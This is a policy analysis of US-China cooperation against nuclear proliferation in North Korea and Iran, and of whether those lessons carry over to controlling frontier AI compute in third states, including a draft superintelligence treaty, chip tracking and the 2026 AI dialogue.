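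On 26 May 2022, after North Korea resumed long-range missile tests, China and Russia vetoed an American draft resolution that would have cut both oil caps by a quarter. The other 13 members voted for it. These were the first vetoes of North Korea sanctions since the Council began imposing them in 2006. In March 2024 Russia, which was by then receiving North Korean weapons for its war in Ukraine, vetoed the renewal of the expert panel, while China abstained. The sanctions are still in force, but the Council no longer has its own experts to report who is breaking them.

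### Iran and the agreement of 2015

In February 2006 China and Russia voted with the majority on the IAEA's board to report Iran to the Security Council. Iran had hidden parts of its nuclear work for years and had just resumed enrichment. The Council demanded that Iran stop enrichment, and between December 2006 and June 2010 it passed four rounds of sanctions, with China voting for each. The sanctions froze assets and banned sales of nuclear and missile supplies and heavy weapons to Iran, but they did not stop it from selling oil, much of it to China. The United States and the European Union imposed their own sanctions on Iran's oil trade in 2012, and China reduced its purchases enough to obtain an American exemption.

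China, the United States, Russia, Britain, France and Germany reached an agreement with Iran in July 2015. For 15 years, Iran would enrich uranium to no more than 3.67 per cent, the level for power reactors, and keep at most 300 kilograms of it. Iran also accepted closer inspection, and the UN suspended sanctions. China and the United States jointly led a working group to redesign the reactor at Arak so that it would produce very little plutonium. The Cold War superpowers had never attempted such practical work together on a third country's nuclear plant.

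The agreement also contained an unusual way around the veto, known as "snapback". If a party complained that Iran was seriously breaking the terms, the old sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Council voted to keep them suspended. Any permanent member could veto that vote, so China and Russia could not protect Iran by themselves. They accepted this when they expected the agreement to last.

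Trump left the agreement in May 2018, although IAEA inspectors were still reporting that Iran was within its limits. The United States restored its own sanctions and threatened foreign companies that bought Iranian oil. It was now punishing many firms from China, which had been helping it restrain Iran. Iran began exceeding the limits in 2019 and was enriching uranium to 60 per cent by 2021. That year it signed a 25-year cooperation plan with China, whose purchases of Iranian oil have more than doubled since 2020, according to Petrovics.

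### Strikes, snapback and vetoes, 2025–2026

Israel attacked Iran on 13 June 2025, and nine days later the United States bombed three Iranian nuclear sites. China condemned the American attack. Iran then barred inspectors from the bombed sites, so the IAEA could no longer account for 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 per cent, a short technical step from weapons grade. The United States did not need China's help to carry out the strikes, but afterwards it wanted Iran to readmit inspectors and wanted other countries to enforce sanctions, and China could obstruct both.

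Britain, France and Germany triggered the snapback of UN sanctions on Iran, which returned on 27 September 2025. Russia and China said the move was illegal. According to Anadolu Agency's *Russia, China veto UN Security Council Iran sanctions panel in contentious session*, Russia also argued that the resolution behind the 2015 agreement had expired in October 2025, taking the subject off the Council's agenda. China was therefore disputing the force of sanctions it had voted for between 2006 and 2010.

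The United States and Israel attacked Iran again on 28 February 2026, and Iran closed the Strait of Hormuz, the sea route for much of the Gulf's oil. A ceasefire followed on 8 April. On 18 June, Iran and the United States signed a memorandum on ending the war, which gave them 60 days to agree on the nuclear programme and sanctions. They missed the deadline, according to Xinhua's *Iran's FM says diplomacy still possible if U.S. shows seriousness* (2026).

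Senate Foreign Relations Democrats said in May that China had shared intelligence with Iran during the war that contributed to attacks on American forces. China denies giving Iran such help. After meeting President Xi Jinping in Beijing that month, Trump said Xi had agreed not to supply Iran with military equipment, but CFR's *Trump Wraps China Visit* notes that Beijing announced no change of policy.

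On 9 September 2026 the IAEA board voted 23 to 3 to report Iran to the Security Council again. In a clear change from 2006, China and Russia voted against, along with Niger. The Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026) says this opposition makes action by the Council unlikely. Eight days later China and Russia vetoed a one-year extension for the panel of experts on Iran, ending a panel whose members had never been approved. According to the Associated Press' *Russia and China veto US proposal for UN experts to keep monitoring* (2026), the American representative said the experts would have exposed prohibited cooperation between Iran and its partners.

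China still opposes an Iranian bomb in principle. When Xi visited Washington later in September, he and Trump agreed that Iran should honour its commitment not to develop nuclear weapons, according to Chinese state television as quoted in RIA Novosti's *Трамп и Си Цзиньпин согласились, что Иран не должен разрабатывать ЯО* (2026). According to the headline of RT en Español's *Casa Blanca* (2026), the White House said they agreed that Iran can never have a nuclear weapon. Under the Chinese wording, Iran need only keep a promise it already says it is keeping, and neither version commits Beijing to putting any pressure on Iran.

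Iran's nuclear programme is getting harder to monitor. In November the IAEA reported regular vehicle traffic at the entrance to tunnels in Isfahan where it believes Iran stores enriched uranium, and asked for access as soon as possible. Trump said that month that he did not need a deal, according to the Arms Control Association's *Trump Casts Doubt on Iran Talks* (2026). *Iran's NPT exit debate* (2026), from the Iranian state broadcaster Press TV, describes growing calls in Iran to reconsider membership of the treaty. On 5 December Iran's foreign minister said talks were possible if Washington was serious, while a naval commander said the strait was still closed and vowed to break the American blockade.

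### Petrovics and the sceptics

Petrovics argues that cooperation against proliferation still serves the United States, Russia and China. A country under pressure from all three has no other great power to turn to, and rewards are more attractive when several great powers back them. Cooperation also reduces the burden on Washington. Shielding Iran and North Korea may leave Moscow and Beijing with more nuclear weapons on their own borders. Poland and Germany have called for American nuclear weapons on allied territory, and South Korea and Japan are discussing building their own.

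This is a good reason for Russia and China to worry, but the danger is distant and uncertain, while Iranian oil and North Korean shells are useful to them now. A government that cares mainly about the current war or oil price may reasonably take them despite the danger.

Petrovics fairly sets out two objections from American sceptics. Some say that Russia and China never policed the sanctions properly. She replies that patchy enforcement was much better than none, and the collapse of North Korea's exports to China in 2018 supports her. Others say that Russia and China are no longer willing to cooperate, partly because the United States left the Iran agreement, withdrew from a missile treaty with Russia in 2019 and bombed Iran in 2025. She answers that cooperation would still be in their interest, but this does not show that they see it that way. She was writing in January 2026, before the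 second attack on Iran and the September veto, which both strengthen this objection.

The dates also suggest that the two partnerships ended for different reasons. The United States and China jointly expanded sanctions on North Korea from October 2006 to December 2017, and stopped because Beijing would not support any more. The sanctions cost North Korea a great deal but did not prevent five further nuclear tests. On Iran, the two governments worked together from the IAEA vote of February 2006 until May 2018, when Washington left the nuclear agreement that had been their clearest success. Russia's war in Ukraine and China's purchases of Iranian oil have since made a return harder.

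Petrovics would begin with easy steps, such as using the existing hotlines and working through the Nuclear Suppliers Group. She also suggests the Proliferation Security Initiative, an American-led effort to intercept illicit shipments, but China has never joined it. Her larger proposal is for talks among all three powers. Trump, Xi and President Vladimir Putin met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026 and agreed to hold a dialogue on "preventing the proliferation of nuclear weapons", in the words of Xinhua's *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026).

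The declaration does not mention Iran or North Korea. According to ABC News' *Trump China trip* (2026), Trump told the others that it was vital to cooperate against proliferation and added, "That's what we're doing in Iran". China and Russia, however, had opposed the war. The Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026) finds no steps towards managing nuclear risks in the declaration, but notes that Xi left out China's usual condition that the other two first make deep cuts in their arsenals. The United States and China last met formally on nuclear arms control in November 2023, and Beijing declined to hold another meeting because of American arms transfers to Taiwan.

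## Proposals and talks on AI between Washington and Beijing, 2023–2026

As the United States and China stopped cooperating over North Korea and Iran, some researchers began proposing that they cooperate over AI. The most detailed proposal would have the two countries stop work on the most powerful AI everywhere, including in countries that refused to join. The two governments have agreed on much less. In September 2026 they announced a dialogue on AI and a channel for warning each other about incidents, but made no promise to act against anyone else's AI programme.

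### A treaty run by two powers

In November 2025 Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute published a complete draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. The Californian institute has long warned that advanced AI could cause human extinction. Scher and colleagues define superintelligence as AI substantially smarter than people at all mental tasks. They want to postpone it until researchers know how to control it, which they think could take decades.

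Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States alone paused AI development, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months, and that if both countries paused, a developer in another country would probably catch up within a couple of years. A deal between the two would therefore only buy time unless they could also stop developers in other countries.

The United States and China would be the first members of an Executive Council, which could add other powerful states later. The council would decide by consensus, so both countries would have a veto. It would appoint the head of a technical body that coordinates inspections, and either government could overrule that body. This arrangement is more openly unequal than the nuclear one, in which a board of 35 countries oversees the IAEA's inspectors.

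The treaty would limit compute, the amount of calculation used to train a model. Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit what models can do, but nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it. Their limits, counted in arithmetic operations, are:

| Type of training | Operations | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| New model | Below 10²² | No approval needed |
| New model | 10²² to 10²⁴ | American and Chinese inspectors at the site must both approve it in writing, and developers may use only listed methods |
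| New model | Above 10²⁴ | Banned |
| Further training of a model that predates the treaty | Above 10²³ | Banned |

The ban would cover training runs smaller than those used for some models that already existed in 2025. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model, took about 3 × 10²⁴ operations to train. People could keep using such models, partly because their developers had already released many of them for public download.

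### Registering and watching the chips

Frontier training needs thousands of specialised chips, so the treaty would make governments account for them, much as nuclear safeguards do for uranium and plutonium. Within 120 days each member would have to find every group of chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, move the chips to declared sites if necessary, and give the technical body a register of their locations and serial numbers. Members would update the register every 90 days and give two weeks' notice before moving any chips.

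The figure of 16 follows from the limits on training. In the calculation that Scher and colleagues use, one H100 performs about 10¹⁵ useful operations a second, so 16 of them perform about 1.6 × 10¹⁶. To reach the level at which training needs approval, they would take

10²² ÷ (1.6 × 10¹⁶) ≈ 630,000 seconds, or about a week

Reaching the banned level would take a hundred times as long, or about two years. Someone with a small unregistered cluster could therefore train a small model, but training a large one would be impractical.

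Better training methods would shrink that margin. The compute needed to reach a given level of ability has been falling about threefold a year. After two more years at that rate, the same 16 chips could do in under three months what would take them two years today. The treaty would therefore also ban research into more efficient training methods and better AI chips. Scher and colleagues admit that banning research is normally a bad idea, but they see no other way to keep the compute limits useful.

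Inspectors would check what the chips at the declared sites were doing. They could install cameras, measure the power supply, and rerun some of the calculations the owner had reported. They could also restrict the cables between chips, because training a model requires much faster connections than running a finished one. If the inspectors still could not tell what the chips were doing, the owner would have to switch the chips off.

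This approach assumes that running existing models is fairly safe. Scher and colleagues agreed in August 2025, but warned that once models could do much of the work of AI research, the treaty would need more intrusive controls that restricted how people used finished models, which is harder to inspect than training.

### What would happen to states outside the treaty

Scher and colleagues expect most countries to join, because members could buy AI chips and keep using them under inspection. Members would normally refuse to sell AI chips, or the machines that make them, to non-members. They would need permission to sell non-members other advanced chips, and could later stop them from renting chips over the internet.

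Such a boycott is conceivable because the supply chain is concentrated. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes about 90 per cent of the most advanced processors, and one Dutch company, ASML, makes the machines that print their finest patterns. Taiwan's position is awkward because Beijing regards it as part of China. Scher and colleagues suggest copying Taiwan's nuclear arrangements, under which it accepts IAEA inspection without belonging to the NPT.

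The treaty would also require both Washington and Beijing to approve each sale of chip-making machines between members. Otherwise a country could join, build its own chip factories and then leave.

If a country acquired the chips anyway, members could impose sanctions and visa bans or go to the UN Security Council. As a last resort, Article XII, on "Protective Actions", would allow a member to sabotage a project with a cyberattack, seize the chips or destroy them by military force if there was credible evidence that anyone was working towards superintelligence. The article applies equally to members that cheat and to countries that never signed.

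Article XII permits these attacks without requiring them. A member could attack without the council's prior approval, and the others would promise not to retaliate or treat the attack as aggression. Soviet officials had to sound out Washington in 1969 about a strike on China, but under this treaty each government would have agreed in advance to stand aside.

Such a promise could be abused in the same way as the Soviet proposal of 1970 for joint action, since a government could exaggerate the evidence against a country it already wanted to weaken. Scher and colleagues try to prevent this by forbidding annexation and regime change, and by requiring the attacker to publish its aims and the conditions for stopping. The council would then review the attack, but it decides by consensus, so the United States or China could presumably block any finding against itself.

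The target might not accept any of this. If it had not signed, it would be free to retaliate, and its allies might help. Scher and colleagues rely on the right of self-defence in the UN Charter, but many lawyers think that right covers only an armed attack that has happened or is imminent.

The veto could also block inspections. Members could demand access to a suspicious site within 24 hours, but only if the whole council agreed. China could therefore refuse to support an inspection of a friendly country, as it has recently blocked action on Iran in the Security Council, and the United States could protect its own friends in the same way. Under Article XII, one power could still act alone, but only by moving from a blocked inspection towards an attack. Members would be "encouraged", but not required, to help look for projects in countries outside the treaty.

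Leaving the treaty would be much harder than leaving the NPT, which North Korea did in 2003. A government would have to give a year's notice and surrender or disable its large groups of chips and its chip-making equipment. It could still face attack afterwards if it resumed the work.

Scher and colleagues concede the most obvious objection, that neither Washington nor Beijing wants such a treaty. They answer that leaders would change their minds if they understood the danger, and that governments could begin with milder steps to build trust. The first answer depends on persuading two rival governments that a technology they both consider essential is more dangerous than losing the race for it. The second is more practical, and would not require them to agree about the risk of extinction first.

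### Denying AI to "rogue actors"

Other writers want restrictions on third parties without a general halt. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, rejects a moratorium because armed forces want the abilities it would prohibit and each side would suspect the other of secret work. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang ran the AI data company Scale AI at the time. Their criticism is aimed at voluntary pauses and treaties without verification. The inspections and threats of force proposed by Scher and colleagues address the suspicion of secret work, but do much less to address military demand.

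Hendrycks and colleagues expect the great powers to restrain each other by threatening sabotage. If one tried to gain a decisive lead in AI, the others could disrupt its training with cyberattacks or even bomb its data centres. They cite American thinking about China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s as evidence that leaders may consider such action.

For everyone else they propose non-proliferation. Its targets are "rogue actors", by which they mean terrorist groups and small pariah states. They want to deny them three things:

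- Chips: governments would track the most powerful ones, monitor shipments and stop smuggling. The chips themselves could report their location.
- Stolen models: developers would guard the weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, since anyone who copies them can run it.
- Dangerous help: companies would detect and block malicious requests, as firms that make DNA to order screen for known pathogens.

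An important objection is that wide access to AI would also help people defend themselves, for instance by finding and fixing weaknesses in software. Hendrycks and colleagues reply that attackers have the advantage in the areas that matter most, because power stations and water systems may run for years without security updates and many viruses have no cure. Their argument is a good case for restricting help with biological weapons, but they acknowledge that it is weaker for software that its makers update quickly.

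They argue that all countries share an interest in keeping AI chips from such groups. This is plausible for terrorists but less so for pariah states, because a state Washington considers a pariah may matter to Beijing, as North Korea does.

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes a "Secure Chips Agreement" modelled on the NPT's export rules. Members would sell large quantities of the best chips only to states that an international AI agency had found to comply with its safeguards. This would extend American export controls that some allies have already joined. Those controls are aimed largely at China, so Beijing might see the agreement as a way to make them permanent. In principle, though, China could gain access to the chips by accepting inspection, an option the present controls do not offer.

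Even people who favour joint enforcement have not settled how it would work. The research agenda *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) calls for more work on how countries could "mutually implement and enforce" non-proliferation. It recommends early agreements on which AI abilities are dangerous and on avoiding secret projects. If the major powers began tracking all AI chips now, hidden data centres would be much harder to build later.

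### Whether China would exploit an agreement

*Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake* (Dodge and Hochberg, 2026) is the sharpest attack on all such agreements. Michaela Dodge is a scholar at the National Institute for Public Policy, an American defence think tank, and Michael Hochberg is a physicist who has founded several chip companies. They argue that Beijing wants AI arms control because it intends to cheat. In their view, American courts would make American companies comply, while the Communist Party could let Chinese companies ignore the rules. They add that a general slowdown would help China catch up, since it is behind in the best models and chips.

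They add that inspectors could not verify an agreement in any case, because the same model can write a legal brief and a fraudulent email with no change that an inspector could see. They say the AI model Claude largely wrote the section containing this argument. They want the United States to act by itself, denying chips, software and expertise to China, Russia, Iran and North Korea while pressing its allies to do the same.

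Scher and colleagues avoid part of the verification problem by counting chips and large training runs, which are easier to observe than individual uses. American inspectors would have to approve medium-sized training runs in China, and both governments would keep using their own spies and satellites. Scher and colleagues accept that the treaty would give up America's lead and might expose secrets. They doubt that inspectors could find a small research project that used ordinary computers. The risk of cheating would grow if a few clever researchers could make progress without many chips.

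The argument is less convincing about third states. Dodge and Hochberg cite poor Soviet compliance with arms control treaties, but Moscow also strictly controlled its nuclear exports. A government may cheat on limits to its own weapons and still want to stop other states from acquiring them.

Dodge and Hochberg's alternative, unilateral denial, also has a weakness. They describe how companies already evade American controls, including a case in Singapore in which three men allegedly misled suppliers about where servers with restricted Nvidia chips were going. China also makes some AI chips. If it became a major exporter, Washington could not keep chips from a third country by itself, just as it could not control the nuclear market in the 1970s without help. Unilateral denial makes most sense if China itself is the main danger, as Dodge and Hochberg believe.

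### From Geneva to Lima

American and Chinese presidents did not discuss AI until 2023, according to *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025). When Joe Biden met Xi Jinping in California that November, they agreed that their officials should hold talks on AI. Researchers from the two countries had much closer contact, and wrote papers together more often than researchers from any other pair of countries.

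American and Chinese officials met in Geneva on 14 May 2024 to discuss AI. The Americans raised China's misuse of AI, the Chinese complained about American technology restrictions, and the two sides issued no joint statement. Each country supported the other's resolution on AI at the UN General Assembly that year, but both resolutions were broad and non-binding.

Biden and Xi went further in Lima on 16 November 2024, when they affirmed the need for "human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". This was a narrow promise about their own forces. They gave up little by making it, since neither government had announced any wish to let a computer make that decision, and they agreed on no way to verify compliance.

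The new Trump administration then changed the American position. In February 2025 Vice President J. D. Vance told a summit in Paris that he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety. That July the Chinese premier, Li Qiang, proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization and an action plan for global rules. Dodge and Hochberg see the proposal as an attempt to build an institution in which Beijing would set the terms.

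### The dialogue and the incident channel

Trump and Xi met three times in 2026, in Beijing in May, Washington in September and Shenzhen in November. After the September summit, both governments announced a dialogue on AI. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), an article on the summit, quotes the two announcements, which match closely except for the name of the technology:

| Subject | White House, 25 September | Chinese State Council, 26 September |
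|---|---|---|
| Name | "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" |
| Purpose | To exchange views on the "risks and benefits related to SI" | To exchange views on the "risks and benefits related to AI" |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Incidents | A "bilateral communication channel for SI incidents" | A "bilateral communication channel for AI incidents" |

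The White House said both leaders had agreed to use the term "super intelligence", but the Chinese text still used "AI". "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI in general, so the American text does not refer specifically to the far more capable systems that Scher and colleagues fear.

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had pressed for the incident channel in talks with Chinese officials the weekend before the summit. *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Americans proposed alerts for AI incidents serious enough to threaten national security. The White House announcement does not define an incident. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that it was also unclear what each side would have to tell the other.

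Beijing welcomed the dialogue, according to The Express Tribune's *China says dialogue with US ‘important pathway’ for advancing AI* (2026). Washington was more guarded. Michael Kratsios, Trump's science and technology adviser, wrote that "international dialogue cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance" and rejected any "globalist scheme of control". His position seems to rule out an international inspectorate of the kind Scher and colleagues want, but not necessarily a private understanding between two governments about what to sell to a third.

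### The exchange due in November and the Shenzhen summit

In a speech in New York on 10 November, Bessent said he expected the two countries to use the dialogue to compare methods for testing advanced models and set up a direct way to alert each other to serious incidents, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He wanted to reduce shared risks and avoid misunderstandings while the two countries went on competing.

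A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that neither government had publicly said who would staff the channel or what would happen after a warning. It is unclear whether officials held a separate session of the dialogue before the end of the month.

At the meeting of Asian and Pacific leaders in Shenzhen on 19 November, Trump opposed global rules that might constrain AI, while Xi called for the United States and China to address its security risks together and keep it under human control (EconoTimes, *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination*, 2026). Xi's proposal did not necessarily conflict with Trump's position, because it called for coordination between two governments rather than worldwide regulation.

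The main result on AI emerged the next day, when Bessent told CNBC that Trump and Xi had agreed on human involvement in military decisions. He said AI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions" (Faisal, 2026, *Trump and Xi Agree Humans Must Stay in Control of Military AI*). He called the agreement one of the main achievements of the trip and said it had nothing to do with competition.

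The understanding covers more than the Lima statement, which dealt only with nuclear weapons, but its limits are unclear. Bessent said humans should be involved in "any" military decision that AI makes, which could include a small drone's choice of target. He then spoke only of major actions, which would leave armed forces much freer. According to *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026), neither side has explained how the agreement would work.

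### Third states in the official talks

Nothing that Washington and Beijing have announced commits them to act against another country's AI programme. The September announcements do not mention third states or non-state actors such as terrorists and criminals. The Lima and Shenzhen understandings concern how the two countries' own forces make decisions. Only the unofficial proposals directly address denying AI to others, and only Scher and colleagues specify when members could use force.

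The incident channel might still serve this purpose. Neither government has defined an incident, so either could use the channel to report that criminals had stolen a model or that a third country was training a dangerous one. Comparing tests could also help them agree on which abilities they would not want others to have. But Bessent has spoken of each side warning the other about its own models, which is closer to the superpowers' 1971 agreement on reporting nuclear accidents than to joint action against a third country.

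## Whether the Cold War conditions hold for frontier AI

If the United States and China extended their AI talks to cover other countries' AI programmes, they would face some of the same problems as the Cold War superpowers. The nuclear episodes suggest five conditions that make cooperation likely. The table applies them to one case in which a superpower refused to cooperate and another in which the two partly cooperated.

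| Condition | China, 1969 | South Africa, 1977 |
|---|---|---|
| Both powers fear the country's success | Mainly the Soviet Union did | Both opposed a South African bomb |
| Each can detect the effort | Yes | Yes, once Moscow had told Washington about the site |
| At least one has leverage over the country | Very little, short of force | Yes, through Western trade and nuclear supplies |
| Neither gains more by courting it | No, Washington wanted a counterweight to Moscow | Yes |
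| The two accept each other's own programmes | Yes | Yes |

Two cases cannot prove that all five conditions are necessary, but the list is a reasonable starting point for AI.

### Who else has the chips

Since 2022 about 72 per cent of the world's AI compute has gone to the United States and 10 per cent to China, according to estimates in *Geopolitics of AI* by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry. All other countries together received about 18 per cent. The American share of new compute reached 78 per cent in the first half of 2026, according to the Taiwanese news report *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026).

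Europe has roughly 5 per cent of the total, according to Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*, which accompanies a scenario about the continent's future. *The Compute Coalition*, a Carnegie Endowment study (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026), found that Europe's major publicly reported AI data centres together seemed to have less computing power than a single site in Indiana. Australia, Italy and South Korea had no large AI sites known to be operating.

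Several countries want to catch up. The next table lists the gigawatt-scale projects that Europe 2031 counts outside Europe, the United States and China. It also lists some of the ties that could affect how Washington and Beijing treat each country.

| Country | Announced projects | Relevant ties |
|---|---|---|
| United Arab Emirates (UAE) | 5 GW | Site of Stargate UAE, an OpenAI data centre |
| India | 5 GW | Border dispute with China |
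| South Korea | 4 GW | American ally |
| Canada | 3.6 GW | American ally |
| Saudi Arabia | 3.5 GW | American security partner that sells much of its oil to China |
| Brazil | 2.5 GW | China is its largest trading partner |

These projects total almost 24 GW, compared with about 30 GW of AI data centres worldwide at the start of 2026. Some will probably never be built, and American capacity is growing too. Europe 2031 forecasts that countries outside Europe, the United States and China will have only about 11 per cent of world compute by the end of the decade, and that France will have the most compute in Europe.

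Almost all of these countries depend on American suppliers. Stanford HAI's annual AI survey (2026) reports that Nvidia's chips provide over 60 per cent of the world's AI compute, with Google and Amazon supplying much of the rest. Epoch AI estimates that five American cloud companies owned 71 per cent of all AI compute at the end of 2025. Third states also depend on foreign models. A chart by the writer Dror Poleg, based on Epoch AI's database, shows that the United States and China account for nearly all the compute used to train frontier models.

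A data centre's location does not show who controls it. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) notes that customers abroad can use many of the largest machines through cloud services. A "third-country programme" could therefore be a data centre that an American company owns in the Gulf, or chips in Texas that a Gulf company rents.

### What Washington and Beijing both fear

The United States and China do not now fear any third state as Moscow feared West Germany or Kennedy feared China. The fear they most clearly share is of terrorists and criminals. Jake Sullivan, who was President Biden's national security adviser, warns in *China and America must get serious about AI Risk* (2026) that such groups could use AI against both countries, for example to make biological weapons or shut down power and water systems. In GCSP's *America and China can be allies against AI catastrophe* (2026), the Swiss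 diplomat Thomas Greminger likewise sees both governments exploring ways to keep the most powerful models from "malign actors".

Even a few Chinese bombs worried American officials in 1964, although the United States had thousands. A rival government's AI programme that is two years behind may worry the leading countries much less, because they would have better models for defence. They would have more reason to worry if the danger lies in a fixed ability, such as designing a virus, which remains dangerous even when someone else has a better model. The United States and China would also have more reason to fear the countries behind them if they both paused than if they kept racing. Scher and colleagues want to police third states mainly because another developer could overtake the two during a pause.

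Governments may also find it difficult to agree on when to start worrying. Sullivan notes that nuclear negotiators basically knew what a bomb could do, while experts disagree about how far and how fast AI will advance. In 1977 a photograph of a test shaft settled much of the argument, but two governments could look at the same data centre and reasonably disagree about whether it was dangerous.

### A large data centre on the Kalahari timetable

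Suppose a state runs 100,000 chips, each capable of 10¹⁵ operations a second, and uses 40 per cent of that capacity. Together the chips perform

100,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 = 4 × 10¹⁹ operations a second

They would take about seven hours (25,000 seconds) to pass 10²⁴ operations, the level above which Scher and colleagues would ban new models. This assumes a cautious chip speed. Scher and colleagues estimate that one Nvidia H100 performs about 10¹⁵ *useful* operations a second, which would shorten the time to less than three hours.

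In 1977 at least 16 days passed between Brezhnev's message about the Kalahari site and Carter's announcement of South Africa's promises. In 16 days this data centre could perform about 5.5 × 10²⁵ operations, or 55 times the limit. It would take 29 days to reach a limit of 10²⁶, so a response as fast as the one in 1977 might arrive just in time. Scher and colleagues chose a low limit because nobody knows how much training produces a dangerous model, but this leaves almost no time to react once training starts.

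Outsiders would therefore have to act while the state was still building the site, and the site's demand for electricity would help them find it. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* reports that chips equal to 15 million H100s need more than 10 gigawatts, or about 670 watts each. At that rate, the chips in the example would draw 67 megawatts. A whole data centre uses about 1.3 times as much power as its computing equipment, according to Epoch AI, which brings the total to 87 megawatts.

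Europe 2031 estimates 30 GW for the world. Dividing that by the same 15 million gives a higher figure of 2 kilowatts per H100, or 200 megawatts for the site. The lower estimate may leave out some of the equipment around the chips, and the higher one may include capacity that was not yet in use. Between 90 and 200 megawatts could supply roughly 90,000 to 200,000 American homes.

A site of this size is hard to hide. Epoch AI estimates the power of data centres by measuring their chillers and cooling towers in satellite and aerial photographs. Electricity grid records could also help, although a state could avoid the grid by installing gas turbines.

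OpenAI took 13 months to get the first 147 megawatts of its data centre in Abilene, Texas, running. The Carnegie Endowment estimates that a large project takes 22 months from approval to first operation in the UAE, 34 in Britain, 40 in South Korea and 42 in Germany. So the United States and China could have a year or more of warning, far more than Carter had.

During that year, however, they would be watching a data centre. A building full of AI chips has many more innocent explanations than the Kalahari shafts did. It could forecast the weather or run a bank's chatbot, then switch to training a banned model without any change visible from above. A promise not to switch would resemble Vorster's 1977 assurances, which left American officials worried that South Africa could still test at short notice. Outsiders would need inspectors or monitoring devices inside before the owner turned on the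 chips.

A state could also take over an existing data centre instead of building one, or spread the chips across smaller ones. Public maps would miss many of these sites. Liang (2026) reports in *US dominates world's largest AI data centers* that the roughly 60 giant sites Epoch AI had mapped by July, some still under construction, were equivalent to only about 27 per cent of the world's AI compute. American and Chinese intelligence agencies presumably know about more of them.

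### Why policing could be easier than in 1977

South Africa mined its own uranium and had invented its own way to enrich it, so foreign suppliers could not stop its programme by cutting off sales. No third state can make frontier AI chips by itself, because production depends on TSMC in Taiwan and ASML in the Netherlands. A state that wanted 100,000 chips would have to get them from very few designers, who would probably notice such an order.

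The trade in advanced AI chips is also easier to follow because factories in Taiwan package nearly all of them. Epoch AI uses customs records to estimate which countries receive the chips. The nuclear exporters who met in London in 1975 had no comparable place where they could count sales of reactors and equipment.

The buyer still depends on the supplier after delivery. Highly enriched uranium does not wear out, but data centre owners replace their servers every three to six years, and models need frequent updates to stay competitive. Where an American company runs the data centre, the US government could also put pressure on the operator directly, a form of control Carter did not have over the Valindaba enrichment plant.

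The United States holds most of this leverage. Epoch AI expects Huawei, China's leading maker of AI chips, to produce less than 4 per cent as much compute as Nvidia in 2026. Without foreign memory chips, that figure could fall to about 1 per cent by 2028. China's part in joint policing might therefore resemble the Soviet Union's in 1977. China could share intelligence and refrain from helping the target, while the United States and its partners cut off supplies. Beijing would have to do little, but Washington would also have less reason to consult it.

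American control of the trade is far from complete. *Covert Compute* (Kondi 2026), a study for the research group C4ADS, traces how restricted Nvidia chips probably reach China through university purchases, traders in Southeast Asia and a large importer. *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner 2026) reports an estimate that more than 450,000 chips were smuggled into China in 2024 and 2025, over four times as many as in the example above. A smaller country would lack China's money and trading networks, but it would also need fewer chips.

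The example's 100,000 chips would cost about $3.1 billion at 2025 prices. Epoch AI found a gap in trade records that suggests smugglers moved chips worth about that much to China through Malaysia in two years. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports. Customs data can reveal a large smuggling operation, though in this case only after many of the chips had arrived. Chips that report their location could give earlier warning, and American policymakers are increasingly interested in them.

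The few suppliers would also have to agree to a blockade arranged by Washington and Beijing. Taiwan and the Netherlands might resist, much as France resisted strict export rules in the 1970s. Liu and Turobov (2026), in *AI supply chain country report*, warn that hosting a company's headquarters or factories does not automatically give a government control. In the AI supply chain they studied, for example, Swiss companies hold nine positions, but production in Switzerland accounts for only one.

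### Rivals with reasons to court the same countries

The United States has strong reasons to help many of the countries in the table build data centres. American companies want these countries' land, electricity and money. In the Carnegie Endowment's comparison of ten countries, the UAE was the most attractive place for a data centre, just ahead of the United States. Phillips-Robins and colleagues want the United States to lead a coalition of democracies that host compute, partly to tie them to American technology. India could also be a useful counterweight to China, as China once was to the Soviet Union.

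China wants customers and friends as well. Sullivan expected more intense competition to get other countries to adopt American or Chinese models. This resembles the 1950s, when the superpowers handed out research reactors to win followers. In the worked example of enforcement above, larger gains from courting a country make cooperation harder to sustain.

An isolated state, as South Africa was, would be the easiest for the United States and China to police together. But a state on good terms with neither would also have trouble buying 100,000 chips. The countries most likely to build an important AI system are the ones both powers have reasons to court.

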